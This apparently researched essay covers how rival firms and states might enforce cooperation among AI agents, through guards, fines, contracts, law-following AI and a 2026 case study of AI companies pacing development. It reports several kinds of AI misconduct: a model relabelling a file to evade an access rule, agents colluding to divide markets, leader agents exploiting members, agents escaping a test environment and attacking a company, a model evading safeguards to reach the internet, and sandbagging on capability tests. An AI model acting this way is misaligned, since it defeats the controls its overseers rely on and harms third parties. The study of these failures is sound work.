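| Guard that checks the file's current label | 5.7% | 93.2% |
| Guard that checks the original permission | 0% | 95.6% |

Without a rule, breaches rose from none at the lowest pressure to 20.8% at the highest. There were no breaches with either the detailed rule or the stricter guard. With the detailed rule in its prompt, no planner tried to send the file to Beta illegally. Under the stricter guard, planners tried in 51 episodes, and the guard stopped them every time. In 44 of those episodes, the planner then finished the task by a permitted route.

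The weaker guard failed because it relied on the file's current label. All 22 breaches under it happened in scenarios where relabelling the file made a forbidden transfer look permitted, and DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of them. In one run, without being told to look for a loophole, the model recognised that the rule blocked the more valuable route, relabelled the file and sent it to Beta.

A good prompt and a good guard produce almost the same results, but rivals could not treat them as equivalent. Firm A writes its own delegate's prompt and can delete a rule without Firm B knowing. A guard can run on a machine that neither firm controls, and it will stop a forbidden transfer whatever the prompt contains. But someone has to keep the guard's record of permissions, and both firms have to accept it.

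Otherwise, the study has little to do with rivalry. A single model makes all the routing decisions in each episode, and the software marks the task as done as soon as the planner hands it to a capable specialist. No second agent bargains, cheats or retaliates. The temptation to skip approval is also small, because a planner that asks for it loses only 1 point. Abdullah X adds that the prompts and the guards came with different information, so the results can't show whether prompts or coded guards work better in general. Zero breaches in 384 episodes is also compatible with a true breach rate of up to about 1%.

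A smaller study in the same paper did include several agents. Four agents each requested a share of 100 units of computing, and the software cut all requests proportionally if they exceeded the total. GPT-4.1 Mini agents achieved 99.7% of the possible benefit when each sought only its own payoff, but 82.5% when they sought the total benefit, because some of them requested what the whole group needed. A cap on requests raised this to 95.8%, even though the agents could not see the cap. Abdullah X found this after the planned analysis and treats it as a hypothesis. If it holds up, agents seeking the total benefit needed a rule more than selfish agents did in this setting.

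### Fining agents that divide a market

In the *Institutional AI* experiment, two agents ran rival firms that sold the same two products, and chose how much of each to make in every round. They could not talk, but they saw past prices and sales and kept notes. They could gain by breaking the rule together, because both faced less competition if each firm concentrated on a different product.

The researchers tested three regimes 90 times each, using six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no rules, and the second added a ban on collusion to each agent's prompt. In the third, a program monitored the market and issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. A firm could earn back its good standing.

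| Regime | Average collusion score (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban barely helped, and the average score of GPT-5 Mini firms rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under it. In the enforced regime, the program imposed 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. The less likely the program is to detect a breach, the larger the punishment has to be, as with the deposits that the boards might pay into a smart contract.

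It is unclear why a written rule worked perfectly for Abdullah X and hardly at all here. One possible reason is that Abdullah X's rule listed forbidden acts, such as sending a relabelled file, while market division emerges over many rounds. Another is that the planner gained very little by cheating. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, an instruction not to collude brought prices down almost to cost. Anyone relying on a written rule should therefore test it on the actual task, with real money at stake for the agent.

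The evidence that the fines worked is also weaker than it looks in the table. The program checked for firms that specialised in one product and for products that one firm dominated, and the researchers used the same two signs to score collusion. If firms had stayed just below the program's thresholds while keeping prices high, the fines would still have appeared to work. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines themselves may account for part of that drop. The paper warns that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

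### Leaving as a sanction

Whoever runs an institution can also abuse it. Members with no court to turn to can still leave, and *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) shows when the threat of leaving restrains a leader.

In the simulated game, an agent that runs its own affairs loses 1 point a round. A group of any size loses 1 point in total, so each member of a group of four loses 0.25. Everyone except the leader loses another 0.6 a round by giving up control, so for them joining is worthwhile only in groups of three or more. The leader can take 0.4 a round from any member, and members can leave only after every fifth round.

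When a member leaves, the leader's share of the cost goes up. It rises from 1/3 to 1/2 in a group of three but only from 1/7 to 1/6 in a group of seven, so each member matters less to the leader as the group grows. With a 99% chance that the game continues after each round, exploiting one member for five rounds earns the leader 1.96 points on average. Losing that member for good reduces the leader's score by 2.26 points in a group of seven, but by only 1.70 in a group of eight. The threat of leaving therefore protects members only in groups of up to seven.

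Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents based on GPT-6 Luna, a small model. Exploitation was common even though the software made exploited members leave at the next opportunity. When the agents started out independent, leaders took 92% of the gains from forming groups. When they all started under one leader, leaders took 104%, so ordinary members did worse on average than they would have alone. The researchers then gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the same decisions that Luna's leaders had faced. Sol started exploiting someone new in 42% of them, compared with 32% for Luna. In most cases where only Sol chose to exploit, it mentioned that new or returning members would make up for those who left.

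In the simulation, replacing members was fairly easy because those who had left a group usually got the chance to rejoin before long. Leaders might have behaved better with fewer newcomers. Among rivals, a member's threat to leave is stronger when that member is harder to replace. A standards body with two hundred member firms can ignore one that leaves in protest, but a treaty between the United States and China needs both countries, so each has a strong threat, although carrying it out would end the treaty.

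### Institutions as software

Every institution in these experiments is also a piece of engineering. The guard is an access-control program, the fines depend on statistical thresholds, and Abdullah X's two guards performed differently because they checked different records. It is therefore hard to treat institutions and algorithms as alternatives. If rivals choose sanctions over better code, engineers still have to work out how to detect violations and how often the detection is wrong.

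Institutions that worked for people still need testing with AI agents, because results can depend on the model. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, organised teams of agents according to seven historical systems of government. In the system modelled on China's Tang dynasty, one agent drafts a plan, another approves it or sends it back, and six more carry it out. This team scored 88% on a set of 23 office tasks with the model MiniMax M2.5, the best result of any system, but 27% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst. With Kimi K2.5, the reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps before the reviewer approved a plan.

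The differences were much smaller on a second set of longer tasks, where the best and worst systems were 8 to 12 percentage points apart. Fei and colleagues ran each combination of model, system and task set only once, so some of the variation may be due to chance. Their agents all worked for the same goal, so the study measures team performance and has no bearing on how to restrain a rival. It does suggest that a review board that works with one company's model may stall with another's.

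### Getting rivals to accept the rules

In the market experiment, the researchers imposed the fining program on both firms. Real rivals have to agree to such a program first, and the firm that expects to gain most from breaking the rules has the most reason to refuse.

Earlier work started without enforcement. In GovSim, a simulation from Piatti, Jin and colleagues' *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), agents share a resource such as a fishery and can discuss how much each should take. Most models used the resource up, and even the most successful preserved it in fewer than 54% of runs. Later researchers added leaders, sanctions, reputations and contracts. But as *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) points out, the experimenters chose those institutions or set limits on them.

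One experiment did let agents opt out of sanctions. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a game in which each received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The software multiplied the pool by 1.6 and shared it equally, so the group did best if everyone contributed, but each agent did best by keeping its tokens. Each round, every agent also chose between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group without sanctions. Punishing someone cost 1 token and took 3 from the target.

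| Player | Choices to join the group with sanctions | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 |

In the human experiment that inspired the game, 93% of people had joined the group with sanctions by the end. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, often stayed out and contributed little. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, always joined at its medium setting. All these models are now old. The researchers did not tell them what to aim for, so the results reflect the models' habits more than a calculated refusal. The results still show that an institution can fail simply because agents do not join it.

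Agents that write their own rules may also leave punishments out. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that agents agreed on through discussion with rules that an outside optimising program selected for them. In a game with a common pool, the program selected a rule requiring agents to spend a token to punish anyone who had contributed less than 10. A group that deliberated required everyone to contribute at least 1% of their wealth, with any shortfall "automatically adjusted". The simulation had no mechanism for making such adjustments, so each agent read the rule and decided whether to comply.

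*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* lets agents in GovSim write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The software then carries out the laws that pass. *SCARCE* (2026) reports that coding agents returned favours and formed coalitions without a vote, although the environment supplied the bidding system they used. Agents in these experiments have a say in the rules, but unlike states, they cannot withdraw from the system that enforces those rules.

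*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts real deployments by how much common authority they have. One organisation may control every agent, several may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. With each step, any single organisation holds fewer of the controls. Most of the experiments above resemble the first situation, since the researcher controls everything, but rival firms and states are in the second at best. The report also leaves out cases in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, which is what rivals fear most from each other.

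### What a contract in code still needs

Contracts seem to offer both consent and enforcement. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn by trial and error and can offer one another binding payments for particular actions. The boards could use such a contract to agree that if one firm drops its check-ins while the other keeps them, the first must pay the second 1.5.

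| | B keeps | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A drops** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its check-ins, A now gets 3 by keeping its own and 2.5 by dropping them. If B drops its check-ins, A gets 2.5 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping them. A does better by keeping its check-ins in both cases, so the dilemma is gone. Any payment above 1 has the same effect.

Both firms have to accept the contract before it binds either. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that payments each player promises on its own do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They also note that some kinds of contract guarantee the highest total payoff but may divide it very unequally. In their tests, 81% of the contracts that language models proposed for the prisoner's dilemma made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the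 other player did. In a game where one player must trust another to share a return, most models managed this only 50 to 67% of the time.

The software in these tests had complete information about every player's actions and moved the points itself. A smart contract between real firms can move money it already holds, but depends on courts and governments for almost everything else.

It also needs clear ownership of the assets pledged. Suppose A pledges 10,000 chips to B as security. The program can give B a digital token that represents the chips, but a bank that lent A the money to buy them may have a prior claim, and if A goes bankrupt, its other creditors will want them too. A court decides whose claim comes first, and if it awards the chips to A's creditors, B's token is worthless.

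The program also relies on whoever reports whether A's directors met. If $50 million depends on the report, A may be willing to pay the reporter almost that much to lie. The firms need a reporter who would lose more than that by lying, such as an auditor who could go to prison. They also need someone to interpret the contract's terms. If the contract requires a "serious" meeting and A's directors meet for four minutes, two honest people may disagree about whether A complied.

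A program can only apply remedies written into it in advance. It can pay B, but it cannot order A to withdraw a dangerous product or excuse A for missing a meeting because of an earthquake. In 2016, someone took about $50 million worth of cryptocurrency from The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, by using a flaw in its code. The code had run as written, and it had no procedure for returning the money. Most of the people who ran the Ethereum network agreed to change its records to undo the transfer. A minority believed nobody had the right to do this and carried on with the old records as a separate currency.

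The political process took weeks, and the fund's investors were lucky that a majority cared. A court's authority, by contrast, is settled beforehand and can be used against people who never signed anything. A court can seize a firm's bank account, question its directors under oath and protect outsiders whom the contract harms. It can also refuse to enforce a contract between cartel members.

### Firms, which have a state above them

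Rival firms in one country already have courts, property law and a legislature that can bind a firm even if it refuses every contract. The boards' dilemma would end if a law required the check-ins and the penalty for dropping them exceeded 1 point. Much of the remaining work would then be making the law effective when AI systems make most decisions.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building legal compliance into AI delegates, so that they refuse illegal instructions even from their own principals. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about "AI henchmen", agents loyal enough to commit crimes for their owners. Human employees sometimes refuse or report illegal orders, and a company that replaces them with obedient software loses that check. The paper also argues that the law can place duties on AI agents without giving them rights.

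If the law required check-ins, a law-following AI chief executive would refuse to work without them, so the state would depend less on catching the board afterwards. But the board could still give the job to a person or another system, and a firm whose delegate refuses profitable but illegal orders may lose business to a firm whose delegate obeys them. The law therefore has to require all firms to use law-following delegates, and somebody has to check that they do. Those checks should test delegates under commercial pressure, because the written ban achieved little in the market experiment.

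Vague laws are another problem, because lawyers often disagree about whether an agreement between competitors is legal until a court decides. A cautious delegate might refuse to negotiate a joint safety measure that a judge would have allowed, while a bolder one might help to form a cartel. A designer has to choose how much legal risk the delegate should take, and a firm would make that choice in its own favour. Laws can also be unjust, and employees have sometimes done a great deal of good by quietly disobeying them. A government that used perfectly obedient software instead would not face that resistance.

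A government willing to regulate AI may still not know enough about it to write good rules. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield suggest that the government should set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would take away the licences of those that missed the targets. Critch hoped that finished research would make it harder for companies to claim that a legal requirement was impossible to meet, and a market like this would also pay people to do that research.

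Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies are paid by the firms whose securities they rate, and they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Clark and Hadfield would have the government prevent this by judging regulators on their results. That works for common accidents, but not for rare disasters. Suppose each of a strict regulator's clients has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and each of a lenient regulator's clients has a 2% chance. With ten clients each, the strict regulator has a 61% chance of getting through five years without a disaster and the lenient one has a 36% chance, so the government could learn very little from a clean record.

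Paying regulators for each violation they find is no easy solution either. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market of regulators paid this way and finds that companies would adapt to how hard the regulators were looking, leaving the regulators little reason to improve. It recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money from any that miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. The government then has to find out what the regulators missed, so it still needs its own inspectors, though perhaps fewer than if it did all the work itself.

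A state's power over firms also stops at its border. A company that dislikes the rules may move, as in the Production Web story, and a foreign rival may never have been subject to them. A state with a large market has some influence abroad because it can refuse entry to products from companies that do not comply, but it has none over a foreign laboratory that sells nothing there.

### States, which do not

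States can make contracts with one another and even set up courts, but those courts depend on their member states to enforce rulings and appoint judges. The World Trade Organization can rule that a country has broken trade rules and, if the country does not comply, authorise the complaining country to impose tariffs in return. The complaining country has to carry out this punishment itself, and a small country's tariffs are a weak threat to a large one. Since December 2019 the organisation has also had no working appeals court, because the United States blocked the appointment of judges, something no firm could do to a national court.

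*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) adapts the idea of law-following delegates to treaties between states. A treaty-following agent obeys its government except where an instruction would break a particular treaty. If two states limited the size of their training runs and used such agents to manage their data centres, the agents would refuse to start any run over the limit. Neither government would have to rely on the other's officials to resist pressure from their superiors.

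The agreement then depends on both governments continuing to use these agents. A government that wants to cheat can replace them, retrain them or have people start the run by hand. The other side therefore needs a way to check which agents are in charge, which is again a verification problem. The agents may still be useful if replacing them takes months and leaves traces, because inspectors could then notice the replacement before the forbidden run was finished.

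Governments would also disagree about what the treaty means. If each state trains its own agent, each agent may sincerely favour its own state's reading. A shared agent would raise the same problem of trust as any other shared go-between. The two states could name a panel to settle disputes and have both agents follow its decisions. The panel would then have day-to-day influence, because the agents would act on its rulings without waiting for the governments to accept them. But a government that loses an important case can still withdraw from the treaty and switch off its agent.

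States can also cooperate without an enforcer if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Tewolde and colleagues tested this with language models. On a scale from 0 (general selfishness) to 1 (full cooperation), models that met the same partner repeatedly averaged 0.59. Mediators and contracts produced higher scores, but repeated interaction needs no outside authority. When better-scoring models gradually replaced the others, the average rose to 0.99.

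Reputation was much less effective. When the models changed partners each round but could see a new partner's past behaviour, they averaged 0.32. When they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, the average fell to 0.23. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. If governments' AI delegates behaved like these models, a state that kept its word to one country would earn little trust from the next. Two powers that face each other for decades are in a situation closer to the repeated game, as long as neither can gain a lead large enough to end it.

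Most AI development happens in companies, so a treaty can use national courts for much of its enforcement. Each state can turn the treaty's limits into domestic law, require law-following delegates in its companies' data centres and fine companies that cheat. These measures protect only against breaches that the government opposes. If it wants a company to break the limits, the officials who would punish the company can order it to go ahead.

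## A test case: the AI companies' attempt to slow down together in 2026

In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies tried to slow down together. The episode shows what gets in the way when rivals have already said they would prefer shared restraint. The company heads dealt with each other directly, so it can't show how well AI delegates would have bargained for them.

### From a staff letter to a call for legislation

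In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sealed environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes this as the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a test. On 28 July, staff at several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*) and asked governments to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma in its headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

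On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared that agents like those in July could do enormous damage once they were more capable. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

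Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. President Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax.

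On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

Later that month, around a state visit by China's president, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. On 29 September, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's company signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a starting point for industry-wide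 standards.

By 30 November, Amodei (2026) had called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and controls on the overall pace. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable a superintelligent system may become compared with people. They also wanted common standards, so that companies taking longer over safety would not lose out to faster ones.

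### Slowing down alone

Every delay announced in these months came from a single company acting alone. OpenAI paused training after the July attack. It paused again in September, after a model got round its safeguards to reach the internet, and said this pause set it back against its competitors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which nobody may use that model to make future models more capable.

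These steps did not depend on what rivals did, so they were not part of a bargain. Anthropic can also reverse its own steps, which Amodei presented as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The six-week delay is only partial because smaller experiments would continue and make up for some of the lost time, as Amodei acknowledged in a note cited in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

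Two firms each slowed down alone, although the payoffs in the boards' example imply that no firm will. Amodei explains this by what he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This can change the payoffs. If a board that drops its check-ins alone loses more than 1 point's worth of staff and customers, neither board wants to drop them first.

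But recruits and customers can only react to practices they can see. Google may be a counterexample. Hassabis supported pacing in September, but Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on a partisan blog hostile to Amodei's plan. The releases suggest that Google's support for pacing, which included no promise about timing, did little to restrain its release schedule, though they don't prove that it neglected safety.

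The pauses are also short, and a company may have selfish reasons for a short pause, such as fixing a security fault before it causes a scandal. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead.

The gap between the wait Anthropic imposes on itself and the wait it wants for everyone is a better sign of the competitive pressure. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, but Amodei asked Congress for one of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Suppose, for illustration, that a company takes 120 days to build each new model and that work on the next one stops during the wait.

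| Wait after each model | Days per generation | Generations per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 134 | 2.7 |
| 60 days | 180 | 2.0 |
| 90 days | 210 | 1.7 |

In practice, work would continue with older models, so the effect would be smaller. But a company that waited 90 days while its rivals didn't wait could still fall a model generation behind within a year. This is probably why Anthropic adopted only the short wait unilaterally.

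### What the companies could not see

Hidden information was probably not the main obstacle. The staff who signed the July letter blamed competitive pressure, which would remain even if every company could read its rivals' files. The companies' leaders also said publicly that they wanted roughly the same thing.

Working out the terms would still be difficult, because a leader and a follower need different deals and outsiders can't easily tell which is which. The July attack mostly involved an internal OpenAI research model, and the cryptography result that Anthropic announced on 30 November came from unreleased versions of Claude. Public releases are therefore a poor guide to who is ahead. Musk's idea of continuing research while withholding its products would make the problem worse, because rivals could no longer learn much from what a company sells.

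Companies also choose what evidence to publish. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlights Amodei's admission that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator inside the company could ask for the omitted evidence.

The more directly rivals exchange this information, the greater their legal risk. Training schedules and release dates would help them set a fair limit, but a cartel would want to share them too. El Financiero's *Cuando la seguridad en IA se convierte en un problema de competencia* (2026) suggests that companies should be able to share safety research, warnings about threats and testing methods with some care, and that the difficulty lies in agreements to cap computing power, ban particular functions or coordinate delays. A sealed program that reveals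 only whether both companies are within a limit would protect their schedules, but a court would still want to know why two competitors had agreed on a limit.

### Whether they may promise one another anything

Firms normally make a promise binding by signing a contract. But a contract between two AI companies to slow down might be illegal, and courts do not enforce illegal contracts.

The main American competition statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to slow down together could fall into the first category as a restriction on output. It says a court would see an agreement to invest jointly in safety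 research very differently if each company still decided its own timetable.

An agreement between rivals can be illegal even if its motive is good. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public, and told the engineers to take that argument to Congress. In their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the subscribers likewise argue that rivals have no right to "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

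According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the subscribers object to companies taking a shortcut by acting together instead of each taking responsibility for its own conduct. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

The subscribers may find it hard to prove that there was an agreement. Executives who praise an essay have not necessarily agreed to do what it proposes, and Musk's remark that research would probably not slow down weakens any claim of a joint plan to slow it. But plaintiffs who win such a case can recover three times their damages, so even a modest chance of losing might discourage companies from turning vague sympathy for a slowdown into specific terms.

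Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Officials at the two agencies that enforce competition law disagreed about the idea. El Financiero reported that the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was deeply suspicious of the requests in Amodei's essay. Justice Department officials indicated that they did not see coordination on safety as anticompetitive. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, members of Congress and some smaller technology companies also worried that a waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

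The Justice Department's approval would give the companies only limited protection, because customers could still sue. In 1940, the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies had no immunity for a scheme to support prices, even though they argued that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved it. A president's signature on a voluntary accord is unlikely to protect the AI companies either, so a reliable exemption would have to come from Congress.

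Companies also lack guidance on milder forms of cooperation. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, complained that the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark". Existing law protects some joint research, but Holland & Knight considers that protection partial.

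Altman replied to Amodei that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before they began. The two men were partly talking about different things. OpenAI could legally admit evaluators at once, because a company can do that without asking its rivals. But a shared limit on the pace of progress needs an agreement among rivals, so Amodei had good reason to want permission first.

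### Waiting for the other side to stop

A company could instead publicly announce what it would do if others did the same. Lawfare describes a laboratory that said it was prepared to halt development of its most lucrative products if its competitors verifiably did so too. This resembles the programs that cooperate once they can prove that their opponent will.

Unlike those programs, which can work out from each other's code what the other will do, a company has to see its rival stop, and if each waits for the other to stop first, neither ever will. The companies could solve this by agreeing on a date for everyone to stop, but a court might forbid that kind of agreement. Using a smart contract would not remove that risk, because competition law applies to an agreement whatever form it takes.

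*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an older conditional promise from OpenAI's charter. If a project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. But OpenAI decides for itself which projects share its values and how close they are, so a rival can't plan around the promise.

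### What an outsider could check

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pacing and compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Those supervisors work for the state, and a bank cannot dismiss them for being strict. Amodei's plan lacked that state backing in September, since Anthropic admitted its evaluators voluntarily.

Critics have questioned whether the evaluators are independent. Amodei had named METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that one of METR's funders was co-founded by someone who now works at Anthropic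 and is married to its president. The same article reports that Anthropic later hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Both articles are opinion pieces, and neither shows that an evaluator has hidden anything, but a rival deciding whether to trust an evaluator's report would also ask whether the evaluator is independent.

Access has also turned out narrower than the companies promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the evaluators but thought the companies were not giving them the same access as employees, in order to protect intellectual property. He also thought a company could easily game a legally required risk report. As evidence, he said that Anthropic had written one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate one that it actually used.

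The White House accord does little to help rivals check on one another. Its signatories promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the company's own board that receives the reports, which do not go to competitors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. None of the four measures limits how fast a company may work.

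*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from AI governance researchers, shows what a stronger arrangement might look like. It describes four versions. In the first, companies pause voluntarily under public pressure, and in the second they agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, one auditor tests every member's models, and all members pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause. The single auditor would solve part of the verification problem, because each company would know that its rivals faced the same tests from the same people. It would also give each company an interest in its rivals' safety, since one failure would stop them all. However, a company far behind might welcome a failure that stopped the leader, and competition law would be an obstacle here too.

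The companies' proposals differ in how easily an evaluator could check them.

| Promise | What an evaluator could examine | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a large training run | Use of chips and electricity | Smaller experiments that make the later run more efficient |
| Keep a new model out of capability research for 14 days | Records of who used the model and for what | Capability research that staff describe as safety work |
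| Hold back a model above a capability threshold | Results of agreed tests | A model that scores low on purpose |

The second promise is a 14-day wait, so any breach is over within two weeks. An evaluator who reports every three months can therefore expose a breach but can't stop it. To stop one, the evaluator would have to see the records as staff create them.

The third promise has become the most important, because Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Under his plan, a regulator could block the training or release of a model that passed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Unlike a cap on computing power, this would also restrict a company that gets ahead through better training methods. But computing power is much easier to measure, and Amodei proposed no specific thresholds, leaving them to an expert agency.

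OpenAI's limit would be even harder to measure, since it depends on how far a system is ahead of people. Someone would have to decide whether to compare it with an average adult, the best expert in each field, or a team of experts with ordinary software. Tests also become less informative once systems surpass people. If people solve none of the hardest problems on a test, one system solves ten and another solves twenty, the scores do not show whether the second system is slightly or vastly more capable. Two companies that sincerely accepted the same limit could therefore disagree about whether either had reached it. Better research on measurement might settle that disagreement, but cameras and tamper-proof chips would not.

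### Who had no part in the talks

The subscribers who sued were not party to the bargain. A slowdown would make them wait longer for better products, but if it prevented a disaster, they would benefit, along with billions of people who have never paid for a chatbot. Only the governments in these exchanges could speak for all of those people, which is one reason to prefer a public process to a private agreement, even if both would produce the same limit.

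Smaller companies were also outside, and several critics think excluding them was the purpose. Sacks told the companies to "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes a familiar way of raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a rule and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. The article compares this to an economist's story in which Baptists favoured laws against selling alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers favoured them because they were good for business.

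This is partly right. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers more time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The leading companies would refuse to take part without that assurance, but it also means that a slowdown would tend to keep them in front. Costs would favour them too. A start-up could not afford to spend $200 million a year on evaluators, but if Anthropic really pays that much, it is about a quarter of one per cent of the $81.3 billion that UA.News says the company raised when it went public in November.

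Amodei's later proposals answer part of the objection. His law would apply only to companies at the frontier, so most start-ups would not have to pay for evaluators. Townhall had complained that the September essay did not mention liability for harm. In November, Amodei wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should remain free to set stricter rules in most areas. A company that only wanted a comfortable position would probably have asked for one national rule and protection from lawsuits.

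The objection is stronger for a company that is about to reach the frontier, because it would have to meet rules the leaders had helped write just as it might overtake them. Legislators could limit this problem by not letting the leading companies choose the threshold, paying evaluators from a common fund, and making the rules expire unless Congress renews them. These measures would be worthwhile whatever Amodei's motives were. Bootleggers profited from bans on alcohol, but that alone does not show whether the bans were good or bad for everyone else.

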